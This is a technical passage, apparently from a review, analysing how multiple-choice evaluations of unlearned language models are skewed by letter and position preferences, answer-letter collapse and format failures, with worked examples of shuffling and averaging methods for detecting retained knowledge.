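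They then changed the labels, and measured the lean by the standard deviation of recall across the four correct letters. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU it was 5.5 points in the standard format:

| Labels | Spread of recall (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A/B/C/D | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| a/b/c/d | 6.8 | 67.0% |
| 1/2/3/4 | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| (A)/(B)/(C)/(D) | 8.1 | 66.5% |
| Letters in shuffled order | 5.1 | 63.9% |
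| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7% |

The row for shuffled letters is the most informative. When B can come first and A third, a pure position preference spreads evenly over the letters, so the figure should fall close to zero. It hardly changed, so the bias followed the letters. Removing the labels nearly eliminated the bias, which is consistent with a letter preference, though in that version the model also had to write out the whole option. Zheng and colleagues concluded that letter preference was the main cause and that position preference was "somewhat present but quite irregular". Without labels, the bias almost disappeared in Llama-13B but was still pronounced in Llama-30B. In Llama-2-70B it even grew slightly on two of the three tests, as would happen if the model's letter and position preferences had been partly cancelling each other out.

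Those models date from 2023 or earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment of moving the correct answer in MMLU with much newer ones. For each model they report the gap, in percentage points, between its accuracy with the answer in the best place and in the worst. Some of their results:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning first |
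|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The gaps are smaller than in 2023 but have not gone away, and they do not shrink steadily with size. Reasoning before answering usually reduces them, though only in English is the effect dependable: GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions even with reasoning. Most unlearning tests use letter scoring, which leaves no room for reasoning. (The labels moved with the places here too, so what the study calls position bias includes letter preference.)

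The 56.9 points for the smallest Qwen model suggest that worked examples in the prompt can themselves create a letter preference. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote 1,000 four-option questions out of random words and picked the "correct" answers at random, so no model should beat 25% by reading them. They then put the correct answer at the same letter in the five worked examples and the test question. Some models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%, because they picked up the letter from the examples. When the researchers put the same dash before every option and had the models write out the answer in full, median accuracy fell by 12.5 to 52 points, depending on the model. The standard WMDP prompt has no worked examples, but an evaluator who adds some to help a damaged model reply in the right format may give it a letter preference.

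### What models do when they cannot know

Letter and position preferences matter most when a model has little else to base its answer on. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, gave 41 open models each question several times, rotating the options by one place each time. The more accurate a model was, the less often its chosen option changed (the rank correlation was −0.95). The changes were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had nearly the same probability, and the changed answers tended towards the letters the model favoured in general. The preference works like a tie-breaker, and unlearning a subject would leave a model with many more near-ties on questions about it.

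Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, comes closer to the case of a model that has lost a subject. The study uses a Ukrainian examination for judges and hides the questions, so that the models see only the four options. Here are the answers of five models on 8,128 items, which Ovcharov had selected because another model could not reliably guess them in this way:

| Model | A | B | C | D |
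|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| Ministral 8B | 2% | 25% | 45% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% |

The first row shows answer-letter collapse in a model that has not been unlearned. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, close to the 29.0% it would have scored by always answering A. (GPT-5.6 has the most even spread, but it was not guessing, since it found the correct option about half the time.) Sun and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 8B for their unlearning experiments, so a run of A answers from such a model after unlearning could reflect a preference it already had. The comparison is imperfect because a hidden question in Ukrainian differs from a forgotten subject.

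Ovcharov also changed the labels, on 400 of the items, and reached a different conclusion from Zheng and colleagues. Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, so its avoidance of the first option did not depend on which set of labels was used. Its preference for the last option did vary, with rates of 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0%. Ovcharov calls the bias "positional first and token-dependent second". But all three sets of labels ran in their usual order. LLaVA was following the label, yet it would also have shown a steady lean towards the first option in this test. Sonnet may be avoiding the first position or whichever label begins a series, and only reversed or shuffled labels would show which.

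### Two behaviours behind one score

Unlearned models can give replies in the wrong format more often than they give answers. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compares two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biosecurity questions, one made with RMU and the other with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). It uses the strict rule, under which a reply is in the right format only if the next token is exactly A, B, C or D. The base model scored 66.5%.

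On average over several rewordings of the questions, about 40% of the RMU model's replies were a bare letter, and about 40% of those were correct. For the ELM model, about 90% were a bare letter, and about 30% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues credited every other reply with 25%. The overall scores are then

$$\text{RMU: } 0.4 \times 40\% + 0.6 \times 25\% = 31\%$$

$$\text{ELM: } 0.9 \times 30\% + 0.1 \times 25\% = 29.5\%$$

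The two models scored nearly the same but behaved differently. The RMU model usually failed to answer but was well above chance when it did answer, while the ELM model nearly always answered and was only slightly above chance. Replies that contained no answer account for 15 of the RMU model's 31 points.

Crediting 25% is only one way to treat such replies, and the choice decides which model looks more thoroughly unlearned:

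| Treatment of replies without a bare letter | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 16% | 27% |
| Leave them out | 40% | 30% |
| Credit each with 25% | 31% | 29.5% |

RMU seems to have removed more knowledge than ELM if replies without an answer count as wrong, but less if the evaluator leaves them out. According to Nowak and colleagues, standard protocols assign a random option to such replies. These random picks score 25% on average on a four-option test, but this method is worse for the reader because the record shows a letter that the model never gave.

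Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, counted replies without an answer as wrong. For most of their experiments, they searched for training settings and checkpoints that brought accuracy on the forget set below 20% while keeping general ability reasonably high. A model that always named an option but guessed blindly would average 25%, so it would usually miss this target. To get below 20%, a model has to fail to follow the format on some questions or choose wrong options more often than chance. The search therefore favoured models that failed to follow the format over models that only lacked the knowledge.

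One of the selected models, Zephyr-7B unlearned with LLMU (a method based on gradient ascent), shows the effect. It scored 18.5% on the biosecurity questions but was right on 68.9% of those it answered, which implies that it answered only about 27% of the questions. The original model answered practically all of them and was right on 66.5%.

The RMU model's format failures depended on the subject. Jang and colleagues found that 95% of its replies to 100 ordinary MMLU questions were just a letter, compared with 36.9% of its replies to the biosecurity questions in their original wording.

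### Does the broken format hide knowledge?

Doshi and Stickland suggested that unlearning teaches a model to withhold answers without removing the knowledge behind them. Jang and colleagues tested one form of this idea. If the RMU model still had the answers and only failed to write them in the right format, letter scoring should find them. For the questions in their original wording, they report:

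| Reply of the RMU model | Share of questions | Accuracy under letter scoring |
|---|---|---|
| A bare letter | 36.9% | 38.9% |
| Anything else | 63.1% | 25.2% |
| All | 100% | 30.2% |

Letter scoring did no better than chance where the format failed. Jang and colleagues conclude that the letter logits contain little information beyond what is in the written answers, and that the format of unlearned models' answers is unlikely to be concealing knowledge. They also found nothing useful when they probed the RMU model's internal activations.

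Letter scoring and written answers agree closely partly because of how the two methods work. When the most probable token is a letter, letter scoring picks that same letter. The methods can only disagree on the other replies, where the score for written answers was set at 25%. The evidence is therefore the 25.2% accuracy, which covers about 803 questions and has a standard error of 1.5 points. This figure is informative because accuracy would have been about 32.5% if the model had known a tenth of these answers and that knowledge had affected its choice of letter.

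But the accuracy of 25.2% would also fit a collapse, in which one letter is always slightly more probable than the others. Most of Khatun and Brown's models behaved this way when the four letters had practically no probability. Counting how often each letter was the most probable across those 803 questions would help to decide between the two explanations. If it was nearly always the same letter, then letter scoring was the wrong method for finding hidden knowledge.

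The RMU model answered about 470 questions in the right format and got 182 of them right, almost seven standard deviations more than blind guessing would give. It was clearly not just guessing, but these may have been the easier questions. RMU disrupts text that resembles its forget set of scientific papers, and the questions it did not disrupt may be the least specialised ones, or ones that a model can answer from cues such as the length of the options.

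Checking this requires the base model's accuracy on the same 470 questions. If that was much higher than its average of 66.5%, the questions were easier, which would help explain why the RMU model did better on them than on the rest. Unlearning would also have lowered accuracy on these questions by more than a comparison with 66.5% suggests.

Difficulty cannot explain the whole pattern, though. The base model got about 847 of the 1,273 questions right, and the RMU model answered 470 of the 1,273 in the right format. Even if the base model got all of those 470 right, it must have got at least 377 of the other 803 right, or 47%. After RMU, letter scoring gives 25.2% on those 803 questions. So RMU removed the base model's advantage in choosing letters there, either by removing the knowledge or by stopping the model from using it to choose letters.

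The same doubt applies to the LLMU model's 68.9% on the questions it answered. That score matches the base model's overall score, so the model lost nothing on those questions if they were typical, but it may have lost a good deal if they were easier than average. Either way, the reported 18.5% mostly reflects how seldom the model gave an answer.

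## What unlearned models do when they must choose an option

Gu and colleagues studied which options unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B choose on WMDP's biosecurity questions. They want an unlearned model to respond honestly that it doesn't know an answer, even when a user asks again, so they added a fifth option, E, which reads "I don't know". Several models chose E on most questions, but they chose it just as often when it contained a remark about the weather instead.

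### A fifth option, reworded and then moved

The experiment has three versions. In the fixed version, option E is always "I don't know." In the swapped version, option E is always "I like the weather in California." In the shuffled version, one of these two sentences appears at a random position among the five options.

Here are the fixed and swapped results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent, beside accuracy on the ordinary four-option test and the share of open questions that each model declined to answer:

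| Version | Four-option accuracy | Chose E, "I don't know" | Chose E, weather | Refused open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.09 | 12.14 | 2.36 | 5.92 |
| NPO | 27.65 | 71.01 | 71.12 | 0.21 |
| SimNPO | 28.44 | 57.17 | 57.23 | 0.00 |
| NPO+SAM | 26.39 | 57.14 | 57.14 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 27.81 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| IDK+AP | 70.70 | 9.77 | 1.86 | 15.01 |

SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, NPO+SAM adds a training technique called sharpness-aware minimization, and GradDiff pairs gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. IDK+AP trains the model to refuse. (The paper's appendix once calls this model Qwen3-8B, but the table and the description of the experiments both name Llama-3-8B.)

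The base model chose option E about five times as often when the option was "I don't know" as when it had other wording. For NPO, SimNPO and NPO+SAM, the wording made almost no difference, so their high rates of choosing E were not due to the meaning of "I don't know". The results on open questions support this, since the NPO model picked "I don't know" on 71% of the multiple-choice questions but refused only 0.21% of the open ones.

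Unlike the other models, GradDiff almost never chose E, whatever the wording, although guessing evenly among the options would have picked it a fifth of the time. It may have favoured another letter, or its choices may still have depended partly on what the options said. Its four-option accuracy is within 0.2 points of NPO's, but the two models behaved in opposite ways when given a fifth option.

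Gu and colleagues plot the Zephyr rates for gradient ascent but don't give the numbers. They report that these rates are also high and similar for the two wordings.

The swap leaves two explanations open. A model might choose E out of habit, or it might choose whichever option is not about biology, which both special sentences would satisfy. Shuffling separates these:

| How the model chooses | "I don't know" at E | Weather at E | "I don't know" shuffled | Weather shuffled |
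|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | high | low | high | low |
| Always takes E | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Takes the option that is not biology | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picks evenly at random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

These are the measured rates after shuffling:

| Version | "I don't know" | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |
| SimNPO | 20.77% | 19.87% |
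| GradDiff | 19.71% | 17.88% |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% |
| IDK+AP | 22.36% | 19.61% |

The fall to about 20% shows that the NPO and SimNPO models were not choosing the non-biology option because of its content. If they had been, they would have kept choosing it wherever it appeared in the list.

The 20% alone, however, would not show that a model habitually picks one position. Shuffling puts the special option in each position a fifth of the time, so any model that ignores content picks it at the chance rate, as it would the correct answer under an even answer key. Ovcharov applies the same reasoning to accuracy: if choices ignore content, the accuracies with the correct answer in each position must sum to 100%. A model that always picks E and a model that picks uniformly at random both choose the shuffled special option 20% of the time, and only the fixed and swapped rates distinguish them.

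Gu and colleagues do not name the model behind the shuffled rates. It is probably Zephyr, since they report RMU results only for Zephyr. If so, the printed fixed and shuffled rates belong to different models. The IDK+AP row is also strange, because this method left accuracy almost untouched on Llama, and a model that still answers most questions correctly should hardly ever choose a sentence about Californian weather.

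### The letter E or the last place

E was the last option in both the fixed and swapped versions, so the bias could have been toward the letter or toward the last position. But Gu and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt, and their summary figures provide some evidence about which it was.

Four of the paper's seven formats label the options with capital letters, one uses lower-case letters, and two use unusual labels such as "alpha" and "mu". For each model, the paper reports the standard deviation, across formats, of the rate at which the model chose the special option. For NPO+SAM on Llama, this was 49.49 points.

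That number is about as large as it could be. If several rates between 0 and 1 have the mean $m$, their standard deviation cannot exceed $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, and it reaches this limit only when every rate is exactly 0 or 1. The model's rate of 57.14% is 4/7, and

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{7} \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.4949$$

So the model seems to have chosen E on every question in four formats and on no question in the other three. SimNPO's figures are almost identical. NPO's figures (71.01% and 44.78 points) fit a model that chose E about 99% of the time in five formats and almost never in the other two. This reading assumes that the printed rates are averages over the seven formats. Gu and colleagues do not state this outright, but the figures would be very unlikely to fit these patterns so closely otherwise.

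If that is right, the model had total answer-letter collapse under some prompts and none under others, so "57%" does not describe its behavior under any one prompt. The four formats with capital letters may well be the ones in which it collapsed. The habit would then be a preference for a letter, because changing the labels should not affect a preference for the last position. Alternatively, the model may have produced nothing that counted as an answer under the unusual labels. The paper does not give the rates for each format, which would settle this.

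### Peaked predictions after gradient ascent

To find the cause, Gu and colleagues examined the first token after the prompt, which determines the recorded answer. They computed the entropy of its probabilities over the whole vocabulary, not just over the option letters as Sun and colleagues did. This full-vocabulary entropy dropped sharply for the models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO, meaning that very few tokens had nearly all the probability.

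They also collected the ten highest logits for this token on all the biosecurity questions. After gradient ascent, a few tokens had very large logits, while those for the base model and RMU were smaller.

Entropy can be low whichever token is most likely. Gu and colleagues describe the favoured tokens as often rare or irrelevant. If the most likely token is E, the model is confidently answering E. If it is an unrelated symbol, E may still score slightly higher than the other option letters, in which case the test records E even though the model failed to answer in the required format.

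Their theoretical account starts from the two ways in which gradient ascent can make a target token less probable: lowering its logit, or raising the logits of other tokens. A short calculation shows why this tends to produce a peak. If $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and $y$ is the target, one step of size $\eta$ taken directly on the logits changes them by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\, p_v \quad \text{for } v \neq y$$

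The logit of every token other than the target rises in proportion to the probability that token already has. If the target has probability 0.5 and two other tokens have 0.3 and 0.2, their logits rise by $0.3\eta$ and $0.2\eta$. The gap between the two therefore widens with each step, and the more likely one eventually has almost all the probability. Real training changes shared weights instead of individual logits, so this example only indicates the direction of the effect.

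*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds a related cause. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so a text gets more weight in training as it becomes less probable. The paper attributes the excessive damage mainly to this weighting. It also finds signs that training lowers the objective further by scaling up the output of the model's last layer. Scaling sharpens the probability distribution. For example, two tokens with logits 2 and 1 split their probability 73 to 27, but with logits 6 and 3 they split it 95 to 5. This scaling fits the large logits that Gu and colleagues observed.

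The account is less convincing for NPO. Gu and colleagues argue that once the forget text has become much less probable than under the base model, NPO's loss grows without limit, like that of gradient ascent. But in the formula they give, the loss levels off at zero and its gradient shrinks, as Zhang and colleagues intended. Until then, NPO moves the logits in the same direction as gradient ascent, and Zhang and colleagues think some divergence may be unavoidable in any method that tries to undo training. The theory therefore gives reason to expect a peak after gradient ascent and allows for one after NPO. It does not explain why the peak should fall on E, since the biosecurity forget set consists of scientific papers, not test questions.

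### How far the collapse reaches

The damage extended beyond biosecurity. The NPO version of Zephyr followed instructions on 0% of common-sense questions, compared with 99% for the base model, and its correct answers on a general-knowledge test fell from 1,591 to 53. Three other gradient-ascent versions also scored exactly 53. Four models are unlikely to have retained exactly the same amount of knowledge, so 53 is probably the score for any model that never produces a usable reply.

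Yet under letter scoring, the same NPO model got 43.7% on MMLU. That is 14.8 points below the base model's 58.5%, but always choosing the same letter would get at most 26.9%. The contrast is starker in the NPO+SAM version of Llama, which scored 51.09% on MMLU even though it followed none of the instructions and apparently answered E to every biosecurity question in four formats.

A model can therefore collapse on one kind of question and still choose answers by their content on another. The cause may be the forbidden subject or the five-option prompt, since MMLU questions have only four options. We could find out which by adding the weather sentence to MMLU's history questions.

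Repeated sampling gives separate evidence about NPO on Zephyr. *Leak@k* draws up to 128 answers per question and counts the question as leaked if at least one is correct. A model that guessed randomly among four letters on each draw would be right at least once in $k$ draws with probability $1 - 0.75^k$, which is 44% for two draws, 90% for eight and practically 100% for 128. The NPO model stayed at 26% regardless of the number of draws or the amount of randomness in sampling.

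So it must have chosen the same letter on almost every draw for a given question, rather than guessing. *Leak@k* attributes this to overly aggressive forgetting that disrupts answer selection. The result fits a peaked first-token distribution very well, but it does not show that the letter was the same across questions, as answer-letter collapse would require. RMU's score rose with the number of draws.

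The five-option test in *Leak@k*, where the RMU model chose E ("don't know") on 62.5% of questions, also covered NPO:

| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 94.2% |

This resembles the result of Gu and colleagues but may have a different cause. *Leak@k* used text scoring here, which compares the probabilities of the options' wording. NPO makes biological text improbable, and E was the only option without biological text. The model could have reached 94.2% by avoiding such text, with no preference for the letter or its position. Shuffling ruled out that explanation in the other experiment, but *Leak@k* did not shuffle the options or swap their wording.

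### RMU and the added vector

RMU models behave differently. After RMU, Zephyr chose option E, "I don't know", on only 8.79% of questions, compared with 3.30% before, and its logits stayed in the same range as the base model's. But how often it chose E varied more across the seven prompt formats, with a standard deviation of 12.13 points compared with 1.12 before RMU. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign of unstable answers.

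A single format could account for all of the variation, because the figures would be the same if the model had chosen E on about 39% of questions in one format and about 4% in the other six. One of the prompts contains a strong reminder to choose E when unsure, and a model that chose E more often with that prompt would be following the instruction. The standard deviation for the Llama base model was 23.67 points, higher than for RMU on Zephyr, so a large value is not unique to damaged models.

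In the shuffled test, the RMU model chose "I don't know" about as often as chance would predict, but it chose the weather sentence only 15.51% of the time. With roughly 1,270 questions, that is about four standard errors below the 20% expected by chance, so the content of the options still had a slight effect on its choices.

RMU in effect teaches the model to add the same large random vector to its activations whenever a text resembles the forget set, which explains much of this behavior. Removing that vector's direction from Zephyr's activations makes its replies mostly coherent again but restores only part of the lost accuracy on WMDP. Apparently, the vector hides some of the knowledge, and the rest is inaccessible for another reason.

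If the account is right, a single word should be enough to trigger the disruption. *Position* (2024) tested this on harmless MMLU questions by replacing one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The correct answer was unchanged, but RMU's accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% on college biology. The base model's accuracy generally rose, as expected when a wrong option becomes absurd.

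This affects how to interpret an RMU model's choices on WMDP, because the options contain many such terms. The model may answer wrongly because of the wording of an option it did not choose.

It is unclear from this account which letters the model should choose. The random vector, which is always the same, evidently does not override everything else, because Jang and colleagues found the RMU model well above chance on the 36.9% of questions where its most probable token was a letter. If the vector did override everything else, the model would choose the same letter every time. Enough of the question seems to remain to vary the answer, though usually not enough to get it right.

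Written replies show a similar difference. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) found that RMU and NPO models both gave highly incoherent replies to WMDP prompts, but the NPO replies were more garbled and had more repeated punctuation. When Gu and colleagues asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, the RMU model produced a made-up description and the NPO model repeated odd tokens.

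Gu and colleagues tried to repair RMU with a method called ReVa, which replaces the random vector with a direction taken from the model's own activations on unanswerable questions. The repaired Zephyr refused 60.86% of open-ended questions, up from 1.36%, and still refused 45.42% after a follow-up, but its multiple-choice results hardly improved. It chose "I don't know" on 3.18% or 7.18% of questions (the paper's tables disagree), and in the table that gives both wordings, it chose the weather sentence slightly more often. When the researchers showed it its earlier choice and asked again, it kept that choice 36.39% of the time, compared with 86.50% for the base model.

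### Avoiding the correct answer

An unlearned model can also get questions wrong because it steers away from the correct option. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, found this after NPO. (The collapse in their title is something else: they deliberately train a model on its own replies until its answers to forbidden questions converge on harmless ones.)

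They turned 84 questions from the forget set of TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, into multiple-choice questions, and rephrased the correct answers so that they no longer matched the training text. They scored each option by its inverse perplexity, which is its average probability per token, and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. They then picked the option with the lowest score, rather than the highest as in an ordinary test.

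After NPO, picking the option with the lowest score gave the right answer much more often than chance on questions where that score was very close to zero. An attacker could use this rule to recover supposedly forgotten answers. Scholten and colleagues' method left no such pattern. With only 84 questions and one small model, Phi-1.5, we cannot tell how common the effect is.

Avoidance and answer-letter collapse affect letter counts and accuracy differently. In a collapse, the model chooses some letters far more often than others, regardless of which option is correct. A model that avoids the correct answer must in some way distinguish it from the other options. It can choose each letter equally often, but its accuracy falls below chance, to 0% in the extreme case.

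The two can still look alike when avoidance is partial. Suppose a model knows and gives the answer on 10% of questions, avoids it on 30%, and guesses on the remaining 60%. Its accuracy is

$$0.10 + 0.30 \times 0 + 0.60 \times 0.25 = 0.25$$

It scores exactly what a blind guesser would, although 40% of its answers depend on knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove.

Avoidance of the correct answer is easier to explain on TOFU than on WMDP. In the TOFU experiment, NPO trained directly against the correct answers, so their wording and anything close to it lost the most probability, whereas the usual WMDP forget set is continuous prose. Gu and colleagues report four-option accuracies between 26% and 29% for their gradient-ascent versions of Llama. These accuracies show no overall tendency to avoid the right letter, but as the example shows, the models could still avoid it on some questions.

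### The missing counts for four options

The best evidence for answer-letter collapse in unlearned models comes from a five-option test in which the models collapsed onto E. The standard WMDP format has only four options, so it is hard to guess what those models would do there. A model that favours the last position might choose D. A model that favours the letter E might choose whichever remaining letter has the highest logit, which could be the same for every question or vary between questions.

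Counting how often an unlearned model chooses each letter would show what it does when it must choose an option, but there seems to be no published count for the standard four-option test. The closest are the five-option counts in *Leak@k*, which are based on text scoring.

Counting the letters in WMDP's answer key would partly check whether the NPO+SAM version of Llama chose the same letter for every question. The model scored 26.39% on the four-option test, or 336 correct answers out of 1,273, so that letter would have to be the correct answer to exactly 336 questions. If no letter is, the model did not collapse completely. A match would make complete collapse likely enough to justify running the model again.

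## Shuffling the options and testing against chance

Reordering the options can show whether an unlearned model chooses answers by their content or by their letter or position. The strength of this evidence depends on how many orders the evaluator tests and how they combine the results.

### One shuffle, four rotations or all 24 orders

Four options can stand in 24 different orders. An evaluator can shuffle each question once at random, use four orders that balance the positions, or run them all:

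| Design | Prompts for WMDP biosecurity | How often each option stands in each place |
|---|---|---|
| One random shuffle | 1,273 | equally often only on average |
| Four cyclic orders | 5,092 | once |
| All 24 orders | 30,552 | six times |

In the cyclic design, each option moves down one place and the last one goes to the top. The list Liver, Heart, Kidney, Lung becomes Lung, Liver, Heart, Kidney, and repeating the shift twice gives the other two orders. Position-balanced accuracy is the average accuracy over all four orders, while fixed-order accuracy uses only the benchmark's original order.

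Neither shuffling nor balancing the options exposes a model that always gives the same letter. After one random shuffle, such a model scores 25% on the biosecurity questions, give or take about 1.2 percentage points. Over the four cyclic orders it scores exactly 25%, because the correct option has that letter in one of the four, and it scores the same over all 24 orders. Balancing does remove the effect of an uneven answer key, but this can make the model look even more like one that guesses. On RippleBench, a model that always answers C would drop from 44.1% to 25%.

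Shuffling is useful because it allows the model's choices on the same question to be compared across orders. Four orders are usually enough to compare models, though some changes will be missed. Ok and colleagues ran eight models under all 24 orders and found that the chosen option changed on 47.2% of questions on average. With only the four cyclic orders, it changed on 37.7%, but the rankings of models and tests were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.997). About one question in ten that looked stable under the cyclic orders changed under another balanced set of four.

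### Finding knowledge under a letter preference

Suppose a model knows the answer to every question, but also has a strong preference for A. Its score for an option (the logit of the letter beside it) goes up by 1 if the option is correct and by 3 if the letter is A. The model then answers A every time and scores 25%. On the question of which organ pumps blood, it produces these scores:

| Order | A | B | C | D | Answer |
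|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liver 3 | Heart 1 | Kidney 0 | Lung 0 | Liver |
| 2 | Lung 3 | Liver 0 | Heart 1 | Kidney 0 | Lung |
| 3 | Kidney 3 | Lung 0 | Liver 0 | Heart 1 | Kidney |
| 4 | Heart 4 | Kidney 0 | Lung 0 | Liver 0 | Heart |

A majority vote over the four runs fails here because each option wins once, so the vote ties. Voting keeps only the winner of each run and discards the scores, which contain the evidence of the model's knowledge.

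Averaging each option's scores works better. "Heart" gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.75, and the others each get 3/4 = 0.75. Each option appeared beside A once, so the preference added 0.75 to all four and cancelled out. The correct option leads by 1, as it would without the preference. The same happens on every question, so a model that scored 25% now scores 100%.

The preference for A cancels exactly when the evaluator averages logits or log probabilities, but not when the evaluator averages probabilities. Averaging probabilities would still put "Heart" first, with about 32% against 23% for each of the others, but its lead would shrink as the preference for A grew stronger. Both methods require the evaluator to save all four scores for every prompt, not just the chosen letter.

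Ok and colleagues give a real example of this pattern. They asked Phi-3-mini which type of energy a radiator gives off, and it answered A in all four cyclic orders, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three orders, A got 56%, 56% and 68% of the probability, and "heat" got nearly all the rest. Averaging each option's scores across the four orders would easily pick "heat".

A method that needs less compute averages over just two orders, the original and its reverse, but it would fail on the organ question. "Liver" moves from A to D and "Lung" from D to A, so each gets the 3 points once, while "Heart" gets 1 point twice. The two wrong options tie at 3 points, ahead of "Heart" with 2. Reversing the list cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but it leaves part of a preference for A alone. Ok and colleagues found that on four-option tests about half of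 a typical model's preference, measured by its standard deviation, remains after the reversal.

If averaging raised an unlearned model's accuracy from 25% to 50%, that would show that the letter scores still depend heavily on the content of the options. A gain of two or three points would be much weaker evidence, because averaging an order with its reverse raised accuracy by 2.8 points in Ok and colleagues' study, for models that had not undergone unlearning. The method finds only knowledge that still affects the letter scores, so the absence of a gain would not prove that the knowledge is gone.

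### Subtracting each letter's average score

The evaluator can also estimate the letter preference once and subtract it everywhere. Let $z_\ell(x)$ be the score of letter $\ell$ on question $x$, and $\bar z_\ell$ the average score of that letter over many questions. The corrected score is

$$z'_\ell(x) = z_\ell(x) - \bar z_\ell$$

In the worked example with an even answer key, each letter labels the correct option a quarter of the time, so the average is 3.25 for A and 0.25 for each other letter. On the organ question in its original order, subtracting these averages leaves 0.75 for "Heart" and −0.25 for "Liver" and the other two options. The correct answer ranks first from a single prompt, by the same margin of 1.

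An uneven key makes this subtraction less accurate. If C is correct unusually often and the model can answer many of the questions, C's average reflects knowledge as well as preference, and subtracting it removes some of both. PriDe, introduced in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, avoids this problem by estimating the preference on a small sample of questions in all four cyclic orders. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes the steps. PriDe assumes that a letter's probability is the product of a preference for the letter and a term for the option beside it. For each sample question, it takes the geometric mean of each letter's probability over the four orders, so that the options contribute equally to every letter. It then averages these means over the sample and divides each letter's probability on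 all other questions by that letter's average, which is equivalent to subtracting logarithms.

With a sample of 5% of the questions, PriDe needs about 1.15 prompts per question instead of 4. In its original evaluation, it reduced bias more effectively than averaging over 4 or 24 option orders, especially when the number of prompts was limited.

Subtraction can replace averaging over orders only if the preference is much the same on every question, because it removes only the shared part. Averaging can also cancel preferences that differ between questions. In the PriDe experiments, an estimate from one subject worked on others, but the models tested were ordinary ones, not unlearned ones. The apparent collapse of the NPO+SAM version of Llama did not extend to MMLU, so an evaluator would learn little about it from a preference estimated on MMLU. The evaluator should estimate the preference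 on questions from the forget set instead.

### How often answers change and where they land

The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model chooses different content when the options are reordered. A model that answers A in every order chooses different content each time, so its flip rate is 100%.

Ok and colleagues prove an identity that connects the flip rate with the letter counts. Record the answers over all four cyclic orders, and let $f(r)$ be the share of all answers that fall on letter $r$. A question on which the model sticks to the same option adds one answer to each letter, because the option stands once in every place. Such questions cannot make the counts uneven. Any unevenness comes from the questions that flip. If FL is the flip rate and $g(r)$ is the share of answers on letter $r$ among flipping questions alone, then

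$$f(r) = (1 - \text{FL})\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \text{FL}\cdot g(r)$$

Subtracting 1/4 from both sides and taking the standard deviation over the letters gives

$$\text{std}(f) = \text{FL} \times \text{std}(g)$$

Overall letter bias therefore equals the flip rate multiplied by how strongly the flipping answers concentrate on particular letters. This equation doesn't require an answer key, and it holds for any set of orders that puts every option in every position equally often.

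In a complete collapse onto A, the flip rate is 1 and the letter shares are 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\left[\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\tfrac{3}{16}} \approx 0.433$$

which is the highest value possible with four options. Half that value, 0.217, is ambiguous. A model could reach it by always answering A on half the questions and choosing by content on the other half. Another model could reach it by flipping on every question, with 62.5% of its answers on A and 12.5% on each other letter. The first model still has settled answers to half the test and the second has none.

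These four models all have an expected position-balanced accuracy of 25%:

| Model | Flip rate | Standard deviation of letter shares |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100% | 0.433 |
| Picks letters at random, 70% of them C | 99.7% | 0.26 |
| Guesses evenly, afresh each time | 98.4% | about 0 |
| Knows a quarter of the answers, holds fixed false beliefs about the rest | 0% | 0 |

The flip rate separates the last model from the others but hardly distinguishes collapse from guessing. Telling those two apart requires the share of answers that go to each letter. A high flip rate alone also does not show that the format is broken, because a model that had only lost a subject would flip often on questions about it.

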